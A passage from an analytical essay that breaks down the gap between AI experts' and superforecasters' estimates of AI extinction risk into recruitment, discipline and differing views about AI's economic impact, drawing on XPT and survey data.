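| Recruitment among people who work on AI | 0.5 to 0.8 | 24% to 42% |
| AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT | 0.9 | 47% |

On these assumptions, between a tenth and three-tenths of the gap comes from something other than recruitment or discipline. Recruitment accounts for at least a quarter, if the summit's attendees and the XPT's AI experts count as one discipline. The older survey found a similar gap, about 0.5, between theoretical and technical groups, which makes the estimate a little more credible. But the margin of error is large. The two 2021 surveys of alignment specialists differed by 0.6 orders of magnitude, even though they drew on much the same small field.

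Discipline could explain between none and nearly half of the gap. The last row of the table can't be divided further, because the XPT's AI experts differed from its superforecasters in field, recruitment and forecasting experience. Nuclear experts and superforecasters also differed on nuclear risk, by 0.7 orders of magnitude, which suggests that some of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters is a general difference between specialists and superforecasters.

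Much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts seems to come from disagreement about how and when AI would change the world. Hadshar reports that when both groups assumed explosive economic growth by 2070 and forecast extinction by 2200 instead of 2100, superforecasters gave 3% and AI experts gave 5%. The gap in odds fell from a factor of nine to a factor of 1.7, a reduction of about three-quarters on a log scale. But the follow-up question asked about extinction from any cause, so some of the convergence may come from risks unrelated to AI.
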